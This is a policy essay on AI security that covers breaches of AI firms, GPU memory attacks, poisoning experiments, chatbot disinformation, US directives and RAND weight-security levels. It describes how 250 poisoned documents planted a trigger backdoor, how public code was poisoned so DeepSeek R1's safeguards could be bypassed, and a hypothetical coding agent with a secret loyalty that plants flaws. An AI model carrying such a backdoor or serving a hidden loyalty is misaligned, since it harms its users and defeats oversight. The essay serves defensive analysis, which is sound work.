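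In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and that they had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, under which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet reported both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026).

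Both sides agree that a small company got into the business software of a leading AI developer. A state with more people and fewer scruples could presumably do the same. Salary records and private messages might help a spy service work out which employee to approach. But access to the business software doesn't necessarily give access to the weights, which a careful developer keeps on separate systems.

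Researchers have also found weaknesses in software that many AI companies use. In 2025 the security company Wiz discovered a flaw in Nvidia's server software that would have let an attacker run malicious code, steal weights and change a model's answers. *America's Endangered AI* describes flaws in open-source software that let researchers at Horizon3.ai run malicious code on systems hosting AI models.

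The same year, a University of Toronto team attacked the memory of an Nvidia graphics chip with a technique they called GPUHammer. It reads the same rows of memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes stored values in neighbouring rows. Changing a single bit in a well-chosen weight reduced one image model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The attacker has to run a program on the same chip as the victim, which might happen when customers share a cloud server. Turning on the chip's error correction stops the demonstrated attack but slows the chip somewhat.

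Heiding and Inglis say there is no evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses they list before researchers found them. These discoveries therefore show what a state could have done. They also show that outsiders can find serious flaws in widely used products before an attack reveals them. This is mildly reassuring about the flaws researchers look for, but we learn little from it about the rest.

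### Poisoned documents and planted news

The strongest evidence on data poisoning comes from laboratory experiments. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data or only a certain number of documents. If the share matters, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

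The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team repeated the training runs with different random starting points to check that the results were not due to chance.

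Attacks using 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and about 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed the same share of the training text each time, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Almost anyone can put 250 pages on the internet, so the number of documents may not be much of an obstacle.

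The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the researchers chose because it was easy to measure. They did not establish whether so few documents would make a large model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. In smaller tests on models that had already been trained, they used triggers that made a model comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. However, the largest model they trained from scratch was far smaller than today's frontier models. A real attacker would also need the pages to get through the developer's filtering and the backdoor to survive later training.

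There is no public case of a state planting a backdoor of this kind in a frontier model. A cheaper method is to publish false stories in bulk and wait for chatbots to pick them up. The Pravda network, a large group of websites in many languages, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced it in 2024 to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, although few people seem to visit its pages.

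Since so few people read the Pravda network's sites, some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for software. There is a little evidence that people close to the Russian government have such an aim. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Russian disinformation from Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But his remark doesn't establish why the network exists.

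Tests of the effect have given different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading or imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, so its higher rate is unsurprising. Alyukov and colleagues thought chatbots cited the sites mainly when reliable outlets had published little on the subject.

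When a chatbot finds a false article by searching the web, its weights don't change, and its operator can exclude the website. If the article was in the training data, it may have affected the weights, and the falsehood will be harder to remove. The tests mostly show what chatbots say and which pages they cite, which isn't always enough to determine whether a falsehood came from training or search.

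### Damage and deception in war

States have also used physical force in war. In March 2026, during the fighting between the United States and Iran, Amazon said drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. These centres serve all kinds of customers, and there is no evidence that the attackers chose them because of AI. But any AI systems running there were as exposed as other customers' data, and improving the models would not have protected them. Public evidence of a state disabling an AI system by hacking it is much harder to find.

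There is also a plausible case of deception. In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Russia has not explained the practice, and some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the planes from drones. If Moore was right, a state carried out an evasion attack like the tape on the stop sign, at almost no cost.

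### How much to read into silence

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Its quoted statement named no country, company or incident. The agency was responding to reports that it had pressed AI companies over their cryptography research, so it had a reason to emphasise foreign spying.

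The claim is still believable, because targeting includes trying to recruit an employee or sending one malicious email, and hackers had already sent such emails to OpenAI. Heiding and Inglis cite press reports that Chinese and Russian services blackmail or seduce technology workers. They also cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. It would be surprising if spies who targeted wind turbine technology had ignored AI. But because the claim also covers failed attempts, it doesn't show that any spy succeeded.

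Intelligence agencies have a good reason to withhold details, since publishing them may reveal how the agencies monitor spies, but they sometimes publish a good deal anyway. In August 2025 the NSA and allied agencies named three Chinese companies that they linked to the hacking of telecommunications networks, and described the techniques in enough detail for other networks to look for them. A similar notice about attacks on AI companies would let outsiders test the claim that states are behind them, and would help the companies defend themselves.

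| Claim | Public evidence | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders steal AI secrets | Strong, from the Ding trial | Not proved |
| Rivals copy models through distillation | Detailed, but from the laboratories' own records | Evidence points to Chinese companies |
| Foreign spies target AI companies | Fair, from failed phishing and the NSA's statement | Suspected Chinese group in the phishing case |
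| Someone has stolen a frontier model's weights | No confirmed public case | None |
| Someone has planted a backdoor in a frontier model | Experiments on smaller models | None |
| Propagandists get false stories into chatbots' answers | Good on the publishing, mixed on the effect | Russian-linked network |
| States deceive military AI | Plausible, from the tyres on bombers | Russian forces, with the purpose uncertain |
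| States disable AI systems | Physical damage to general data centres in wartime | Strikes during the war with Iran |

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because the public probably wouldn't hear about one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has secretly copied a frontier model's weights. If such a theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 44%. With a four-in-five chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The one-in-five chance seems closer to the truth, because such a theft is easy to miss and a spy service has good reason to keep it secret.

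The best open-weight Chinese models remain months behind the best American models. If China had stolen the American models and passed them to its companies, their products might have caught up, so the gap is some indirect evidence against wide commercial use of stolen weights. It is much weaker evidence against the government keeping a stolen copy for its own hackers.

Companies' own statements also call for caution. A developer that admits a breach may lose customers, and a company may keep a break-in private, as OpenAI did in 2023. A developer that accuses Chinese rivals may win export controls or government help, and a start-up like Cathedral attracts clients by finding something alarming. These interests do not make the statements false, but they are a reason to prefer court evidence and records that outsiders can check.

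## What defence and intelligence agencies can contribute

Defence and intelligence agencies have to protect the AI that soldiers and analysts use, and they can help private laboratories withstand foreign spies. The first task grew in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Agencies can set conditions for the systems they buy, but a laboratory can turn down their help with the rest of its work.

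### What President Trump ordered

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, defines AI security by the usual three properties, but applies them "from design through deployment" and at every layer from chips and cloud services to data, models and finished applications. The definition therefore covers both guarding a data centre and checking training data.

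The memorandum defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or data leaks, whether or not anyone intended the harm. An agency could therefore use one procedure for both a poisoned model and a botched update, which is sensible because staff often can't tell them apart at first. The definition fits control incidents less well, because an agent that does its task perfectly while breaking into another company's computers hasn't obviously degraded or leaked anything.

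The memorandum's firmest rule is that agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year. Many readers saw this as a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

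A contract doesn't restrain an enemy, so the "other means" matter. An agency could run its copy of a model on machines the vendor can't reach, so that a spy who had broken into the vendor couldn't send the agency a corrupted update. But genuine security fixes would also arrive more slowly, because somebody would have to approve them, and the agency would have another copy of the weights to guard.

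The rule also doesn't cover the government's own decisions. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between the company and the administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). They regained access after the administration lifted its restrictions. A second supplier would have helped more than a stricter contract, and the memorandum directs agencies to buy from several.

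### Partnerships and missed deadlines

President Trump gave the NSA, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" private laboratories. These may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint mock attacks on AI systems, helping to vet staff and making data centres more secure. The agencies may also support security research that the laboratories can't do alone.

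The NSA helps defend AI systems through a centre it founded in September 2023 within its office for working with private companies on cybersecurity, according to the agency. Breaking Defense reported at the time that an internal study had found adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI. By 2024 the wider office had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies, according to The Washington Times (2024).

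The centre began as the AI Security Center and is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the NSA's website, its mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. A laboratory's unreleased research model might fall outside both categories. NSPM-11 partly closes that gap by offering willing laboratories technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

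In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on distillation campaigns against American AI companies. Such warnings can help a company recognise an attack that has already hit its competitors. In the title, the agencies attribute the campaigns to AI companies based in China and do not mention the Chinese government, which is consistent with the public evidence.

President Trump also ordered a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all agencies that do national security work. Shared practices could let one agency rely on another's checks instead of repeating them. A separate roadmap for computing facilities was to include an AI test range, if Congress provided the money. The memorandum doesn't describe the range in detail, but testers could presumably use it to try to defeat a drone's software by painting vehicles or jamming its sensors.

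| Task | Due in 2026 | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap that includes a test range | 3 September | None apparent |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | None apparent |
| Partnerships with AI companies | 3 October | The NSA says it is working with laboratories |
| Joint assurance strategy | 3 October | None apparent |

The evidence on partnerships is thin. In its statement of 8 December, the NSA said it was working with the laboratories to defend their "models, research, and people", but it did not describe any particular project (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Four senior officials have to review the joint strategy before publication, and the agencies may have finished the other tasks in secret, but suppliers can't prepare for security requirements they haven't seen.

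Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, assessed NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations within days of its signing. He thinks the government is learning to manage its dependence on a technology that it didn't design and can't replicate. Under President Biden, frontier models went to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies and makes reliability a condition of the contract. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund staff, computing power and independent evaluation.

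Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues Biden's policy more than it changes it. He thinks its main difficulty is credibility, because many people doubt that this administration will respect the limits it has written down. The civil liberties group EPIC likewise thinks the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

In-house testing makes sense for weapons, because the testers need secret knowledge of how an enemy fights. But it also lets a department in a hurry to adopt a system judge whether the system is ready. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about military AI before NSPM-11 existed. Independent evaluators with security clearances could reduce this conflict of interest without publishing the weaknesses they find.

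### Corrupting data as a military strategy

An army that relies on AI to interpret the battlefield gives its enemy a reason to corrupt the information the AI uses. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that data corruption could therefore become a military strategy. American forces used one such AI system, Maven, in the conflict with Iran for targeting decisions and other tasks. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. Officers can't check all the data behind a recommendation, so an enemy who can't deceive them directly can try to corrupt the software's data instead.

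*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) describes a fictional battle in which a tank brigade uses scout drones and a vision system to find targets. The enemy tricks the system into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the tank crews shoot at comrades two miles away. The brigade wins the battle but loses six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles to friendly fire. Waltzman and Szayna based the story on a real event in which the tanks had no such vision system, so it illustrates the danger but isn't evidence of an attack on AI.

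In the story, the enemy fools the system during the battle. An enemy could also cause the same mistake by labelling grenade flashes as cannon fire in the training data months earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system sees 1,000 flashes in a day, of which 20 come from enemy cannon. It correctly reports 19 of the 20 and mistakes 1% of the other 980 flashes for cannon, so about two in three of its alarms are real. If poisoned training data increases that 1% to 10%, the system still reports the same 19 cannon but also gives 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is real.

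If the crews trust the alarms, they may shoot at friendly forces, and if they ignore them, they may miss the 19 real guns. The enemy gains either way, even though the system detects enemy guns as well as before. A tester who checked only whether it detected them would miss the problem.

Waltzman and Szayna recommend that operators be able to see what the system is doing and override it, and that the army keep testing systems that learn in use. They also recommend that operators step in regularly to avoid trusting the system too much. In the tank example, a crew could check a reported gun against the known positions of friendly vehicles. But IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in these tools can lead to misidentified targets even when a human is formally in control.

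Poisoning data to attack an army may also harm civilians, because armies and companies often train their models on the same data. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) points out that the person who uses a poisoned model may never see the original manipulation. For example, an enemy who falsified a public map to send a supply convoy down the wrong road might also misdirect ambulances. Unlike the army, which can switch to its own maps, the ambulance service may have no alternative.

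An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the Pentagon is paying for tools to detect fake images and recordings while neglecting poisoned models. It also says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered such poisoning in its own systems. The case for checking military data therefore rests mainly on what an enemy could do, but some checks are inexpensive. An agency can keep a record of where its data came from and a clean copy to compare with the current version.

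Armed forces could also poison data themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States may covertly make an adversary's AI less reliable and must expect the same in return. The law is unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that whether poisoning breaks the international rule against interfering in another state's affairs depends largely on what the attacker means to achieve, and much less on whether the data is public or private. Poisoning public data carries more practical risk, because American developers might also train on it.

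### Five levels of security for model weights

Armed forces worry most about corrupted systems, while frontier laboratories also have to worry about theft. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
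| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The RAND team also listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. Only five, including distillation and flaws in machine-learning software, are specific to AI. The others include stolen passwords, bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. Defence and intelligence agencies have long experience with many of these, which is a good reason to involve them even if they know little about machine learning.

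In a 2025 essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, proposed a national effort to reach the top level within two to three years. The White House would coordinate work on hardware, software, staff and buildings, and on security operations covering all of them. Nevo wrote that companies' published plans fell well short of that level. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

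The buildings would be the most expensive part. Nevo believed no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would first build small secure sites that could run models but not train them. If those worked, the government would build full-scale centres with private partners, own them and limit entry to vetted people. Nevo expected this to cost tens of billions of dollars.

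The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would also carry out authorised attacks on important AI systems every three months. They would use physical intrusion, employees' credentials and zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Commercial testers can't reproduce all of these techniques. The laboratories would then have to fix the most serious weaknesses quickly.

An agency that uses a secret flaw against a laboratory in these tests must reveal it for the laboratory to fix it, and may then lose a way into foreign networks. Agencies therefore have a reason to hold back their best techniques, so a laboratory that passed the test might still be open to a foreign service that had found the flaws they withheld.

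Nevo wanted the tools ready without requiring every company to use them immediately. This is sensible because it is uncertain which models will matter. Encryption and access controls can wait until a model needs them. A secure data centre takes much longer to build, so the government would have to commit most of the funding before it knew whether the centre was necessary.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

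Level 5 also covers malicious changes to a model, but developers have given these less attention than theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A model with a secret loyalty would not need a trigger, as an ordinary backdoor does, because it would look for chances to help the attacker in whatever it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne thought models couldn't yet do this but might soon.

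They describe one case of poisoning outside the laboratory, and it involved no state. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. By their account, this let users get past the model's safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne also imagine how a state could use the method in 2028. Chinese spies work out which data an American developer's filters let through, and fill public code repositories with it. A coding agent trained on this data writes subtle security flaws only when it detects American software. The flaws might also require a second trigger, such as a company's name, that is missing from the developer's tests. By the time researchers discover the backdoor nine months later, banks and government agencies can no longer tell which of their code is safe.

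They make four recommendations:

1. Intelligence agencies should test whether they can break into AI developers' infrastructure, while private machine-learning security companies try to poison the models.
2. NIST should write voluntary technical guidance on protecting AI systems throughout development and use.
3. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where frontier developers and security agencies share threat intelligence.
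4. The government's advanced research agencies, such as the Pentagon's DARPA, should recruit three programme managers. One would work on detecting subverted models, another on securing infrastructure, and the third on AI control, which means catching and blocking a model's harmful actions even if nobody can be sure the model is clean.

The first recommendation divides the work well, because intelligence officers know how to enter a guarded network, while private specialists probably know more about poisoning a model. The second and third recommendations depend mainly on civilian departments, which suggests that even a defence against foreign spies needs the security agencies for only part of the work.

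### What a company can't do for itself

Secret intelligence could be especially valuable against backdoors. A developer can look for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights or behaviour, but may not know what triggers it. If the trigger were ten random lower-case letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take nearly 4,500 years. An intelligence agency that had learned the trigger from a source abroad could tell the developer, perhaps through the few cleared employees whom Heiding and Inglis propose.

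Companies can't defend themselves against an armed attack by a state. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* attributes the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf to a strategic decision by Iran, and describes disruption ranging from banking to consumer services. A company can move its work to another site, but only armed forces can lawfully shoot down the drones. Those forces can't protect every data centre, so officials would have to choose the few that matter most.

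Agencies have less to offer on machine learning. Waltzman and Szayna describe an experiment in which rotating a revolver in an image made a vision system mistake it for a mousetrap. They thought most people who respond to computer break-ins had no experience with such attacks and would need colleagues with different skills. The NSA is better placed than most agencies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack leading models in tests, and reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. If that is right, the government depends heavily on one agency that also breaks codes and defends networks.

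President Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to begin setting up a reserve of outside experts. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that the agencies don't have enough specialists of their own. Defense One reported in June 2026 that the Government Accountability Office had found that the Pentagon cut its workforce with little analysis. It isn't clear how many of the people who left worked on AI.

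Agencies may find it harder to gain laboratories' trust than to find staff. A laboratory that asks the NSA for help reveals its research to an agency with its own interest in the results. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in December 2026 that the NSA was considering a rule giving it the first look at important findings in AI code-breaking. The NSA said it wasn't slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. If laboratories expect a request for help to lead to restrictions, they may report fewer suspicious events, and the NSA would know less about the spies it is trying to stop.

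The government could make cooperation safer by separating the people who help a laboratory from those who might restrict its research or use its discoveries. A written agreement could limit what the helpers pass on, and an outside inspector could check compliance. The laboratories would still have to trust the agencies to protect their secrets, and the breach of a CIA system in November 2026 gives them a reason to ask how the agencies would do that.

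## What technology policy can contribute, and who should lead it

Civilian departments influence companies mainly through the courts, legal standards and large purchases. A laboratory can decline the NSA's help more easily than it can ignore any of these. These departments also deal with the hospitals and software suppliers that use AI, most of which fall outside NSPM-11 because they do no national security work.

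### What each tool changes

A company weighs the cost of security against its own likely losses, and each civilian tool changes a different part of that calculation. For example, research funding lowers the cost of protection, while a binding standard raises the cost of going without it. Each tool has a voluntary and a binding version.

| Tool | Voluntary version | Binding version |
|---|---|---|
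| Security standard | An agency publishes advice | A regulator inspects companies and fines those that fall short |
| Purchasing condition | Secure products score extra points in a bid | An agency may buy only products that meet the standard |
| Incident reporting | A company reports when it wants help | A company must report by a deadline |
| Liability relief | A company that chooses to follow a standard gains protection in court | A company that ignores the standard pays for the harm |
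| Research funding | Developers may use the results | Developers that take the money must adopt or publish the results |
| Critical infrastructure designation | Companies join in planning and get help first | Companies must meet minimum controls and report incidents |

A voluntary standard can be enough for a company that wants to be secure but doesn't know how, such as a clinic buying its first AI system. It would not change the decision of the reluctant firm in the earlier example, which knew what to buy but would have lost money by buying it.

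In *America's Endangered AI*, Heiding and Inglis propose that both federal buyers and cyber insurers reward AI systems that demonstrably withstand attack. Insurance could reach companies that federal purchasing conditions miss, such as a clinic that pays insurance premiums but sells nothing to the government.

Liability relief should be limited, because a company protected from every lawsuit after a break-in would have less reason to prevent one. It makes more sense to protect the steps a company takes after discovering an intruder, such as shutting down a customer's ordering system to contain the damage.

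### Why a company might hide a break-in

Suppose an intruder gets into an AI company. In this invented example, reporting the breach would take $1 million of staff time and carry a 10% chance of an investigation that ends in a $30 million penalty, which the company would otherwise escape. The government's help would be worth $2 million to the company. Reporting would therefore leave it $2 million worse off on average, so it stays quiet, even if a warning would have saved other companies far more.

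A duty to report break-ins changes a company's decision only if the fine for not reporting is large enough. If one hidden break-in in ten is discovered, the fine has to exceed 20 million dollars. The government could instead promise not to use a report against the company that made it. The company would then gain 1 million dollars by reporting, and no fine would be necessary. But the promise can't stop customers from leaving when they learn of the break-in, so a duty to report with some protection for the reports is probably the safest design.

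Part of such a duty is already law. Once CISA's rules take effect, a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours. This requirement would cover an AI laboratory only if it counts as critical infrastructure.

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as health care and energy, but AI is not one of them. Heiding and Inglis want Congress to add AI systems and their supply chains to the list. CISA could then set and enforce minimum security requirements, receive compulsory reports from AI laboratories and coordinate the response to an attack. In return, AI companies would get priority access to federal help.

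The label alone wouldn't achieve this. A president can name a new sector without Congress, but much of what companies in the existing sectors do with CISA is voluntary, so Congress would have to write the powers into law and decide which companies the law covers. A sector that included every AI system would include even a shop's chatbot. Congress could instead designate only certain things, such as the storage of frontier models' weights and the services that many hospitals share.

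### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. He wrote that advanced AI raises national security questions that call for "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", and assigned work to about a dozen of them. Most of that work concerns what AI can do to other computers.

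| Part of the order | Who leads | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Faster defence of government networks | The Pentagon, CISA and the committee for national security systems | Computers in general, including any AI that runs on them |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury | Software in general |
| Classified tests of how well models can hack | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury | Everyone, against what AI can do |
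| Early government access to the most capable models | The same three | Everyone, against what AI can do |
| Prosecution of people who hack with AI | The Department of Justice | Victims of attacks carried out with AI |

The order opens with a policy statement that includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the tasks that follow is specifically about stopping someone from copying a model's weights. The order's clearest protection for AI systems is a requirement that officials with early access to a model follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders, so that the government's copy doesn't become an easier target than the developer's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a shift from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example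 of AI security. That description fits NSPM-11 better than it fits this order.

For early access, the NSA's director first decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A shorter period means less delay for the developer but gives the testers less time to find anything.

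President Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He may have had little choice. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to hand over a model. China, by contrast, has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, and the European Union has imposed documentation duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

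Developers have less freedom to choose than it seems, though. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a company can refuse early access but can't opt out of the NSA's classified benchmarking. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer may therefore consider more than whether the tests are useful. It might cooperate because it fears the same treatment, or hold a model back because early access could reveal abilities that lead to a restriction.

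The order also duplicates some civilian work. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for tests led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements with NIST, which CAISI is part of. The NSA now has the final say on which models need special attention. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Two sets of tests might catch more problems than one, but a developer could reasonably ask which result counts if they disagree.

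### Gold Eagle

The Treasury had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. Its members are supposed to divide up the search for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide what to fix first. The White House launched it twelve days late as Gold Eagle. It promised to fix flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" but didn't name the companies taking part (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*).

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's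 promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which patches to install first. That would be useful, since the outages of November 2026 suggest that hurried patching can itself bring a system down.

This kind of clearinghouse suits flaws in code, such as the one Wiz found in Nvidia's server software. It is much less useful against poisoned weights, which a patch may not fix.

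The Treasury also has to fund Gold Eagle and keep it secure. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump gave it no new money, and the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for any in its 2027 budget. The Service also warns that a federal store of sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers. In November the Treasury's financial-crime bureau took some systems offline after a cyber incident, according to *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026). Nothing indicates that the incident affected Gold Eagle, but a company considering reporting an unfixed flaw to the Treasury has reason to worry that others might read the report.

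The model tests and the early-access scheme were due by 1 August. The testing process is classified, so outsiders can't easily check how far the agencies have got.

### An accord and a task force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

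The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

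The timetable mostly covers how models behave. An auditor could also check who can copy the weights, and probably should, but the published commitments refer to model safety, not theft. A company could therefore meet every deadline without making its models any harder to steal.

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force to put the accord into practice, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The charter they adopted on 15 October gave them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026)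 in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. They didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

The most useful measure for AI security may be a reporting system that Michael is to build. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at AI laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Companies have no general legal duty to notify the task force, but its leaders have now officially warned them of possible consequences if they don't.

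### One corrupted update, two victims

A hypothetical incident shows how these arrangements might work together. A medium-sized software company sells a model that forecasts what supplies its customers will need. A foreign spy gets into the company's systems and replaces the weights in the model's next update. The new version works normally, except that it orders too few of certain products. A hospital group and a military unit that orders spare parts both install it.

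| Step | Hospital group | Military supply unit |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the problem | A pharmacist who runs short of a drug | An officer who runs short of a part |
| Investigates | The vendor, then perhaps the FBI and CISA | The Pentagon, then perhaps the NSA |
| Warns others | The vendor or CISA | The Pentagon |
| Repairs the system | The hospital's own staff, with the vendor | The unit, with the Pentagon's approval |
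| Informs allies | CISA, through civilian agencies | The Pentagon and NSA, through military and intelligence channels |

The first step has a gap because neither victim knows about the other. Suppose each normally sees three bad orders a week and now sees six. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one week in 12, so neither would be alarmed. Someone with both sets of records would see 12 bad orders instead of the usual six, and chance would produce 12 or more in only about one week in 50. With more customers, the pattern would be unmistakable. The vendor could combine the complaints, but no agency is responsible for doing so.

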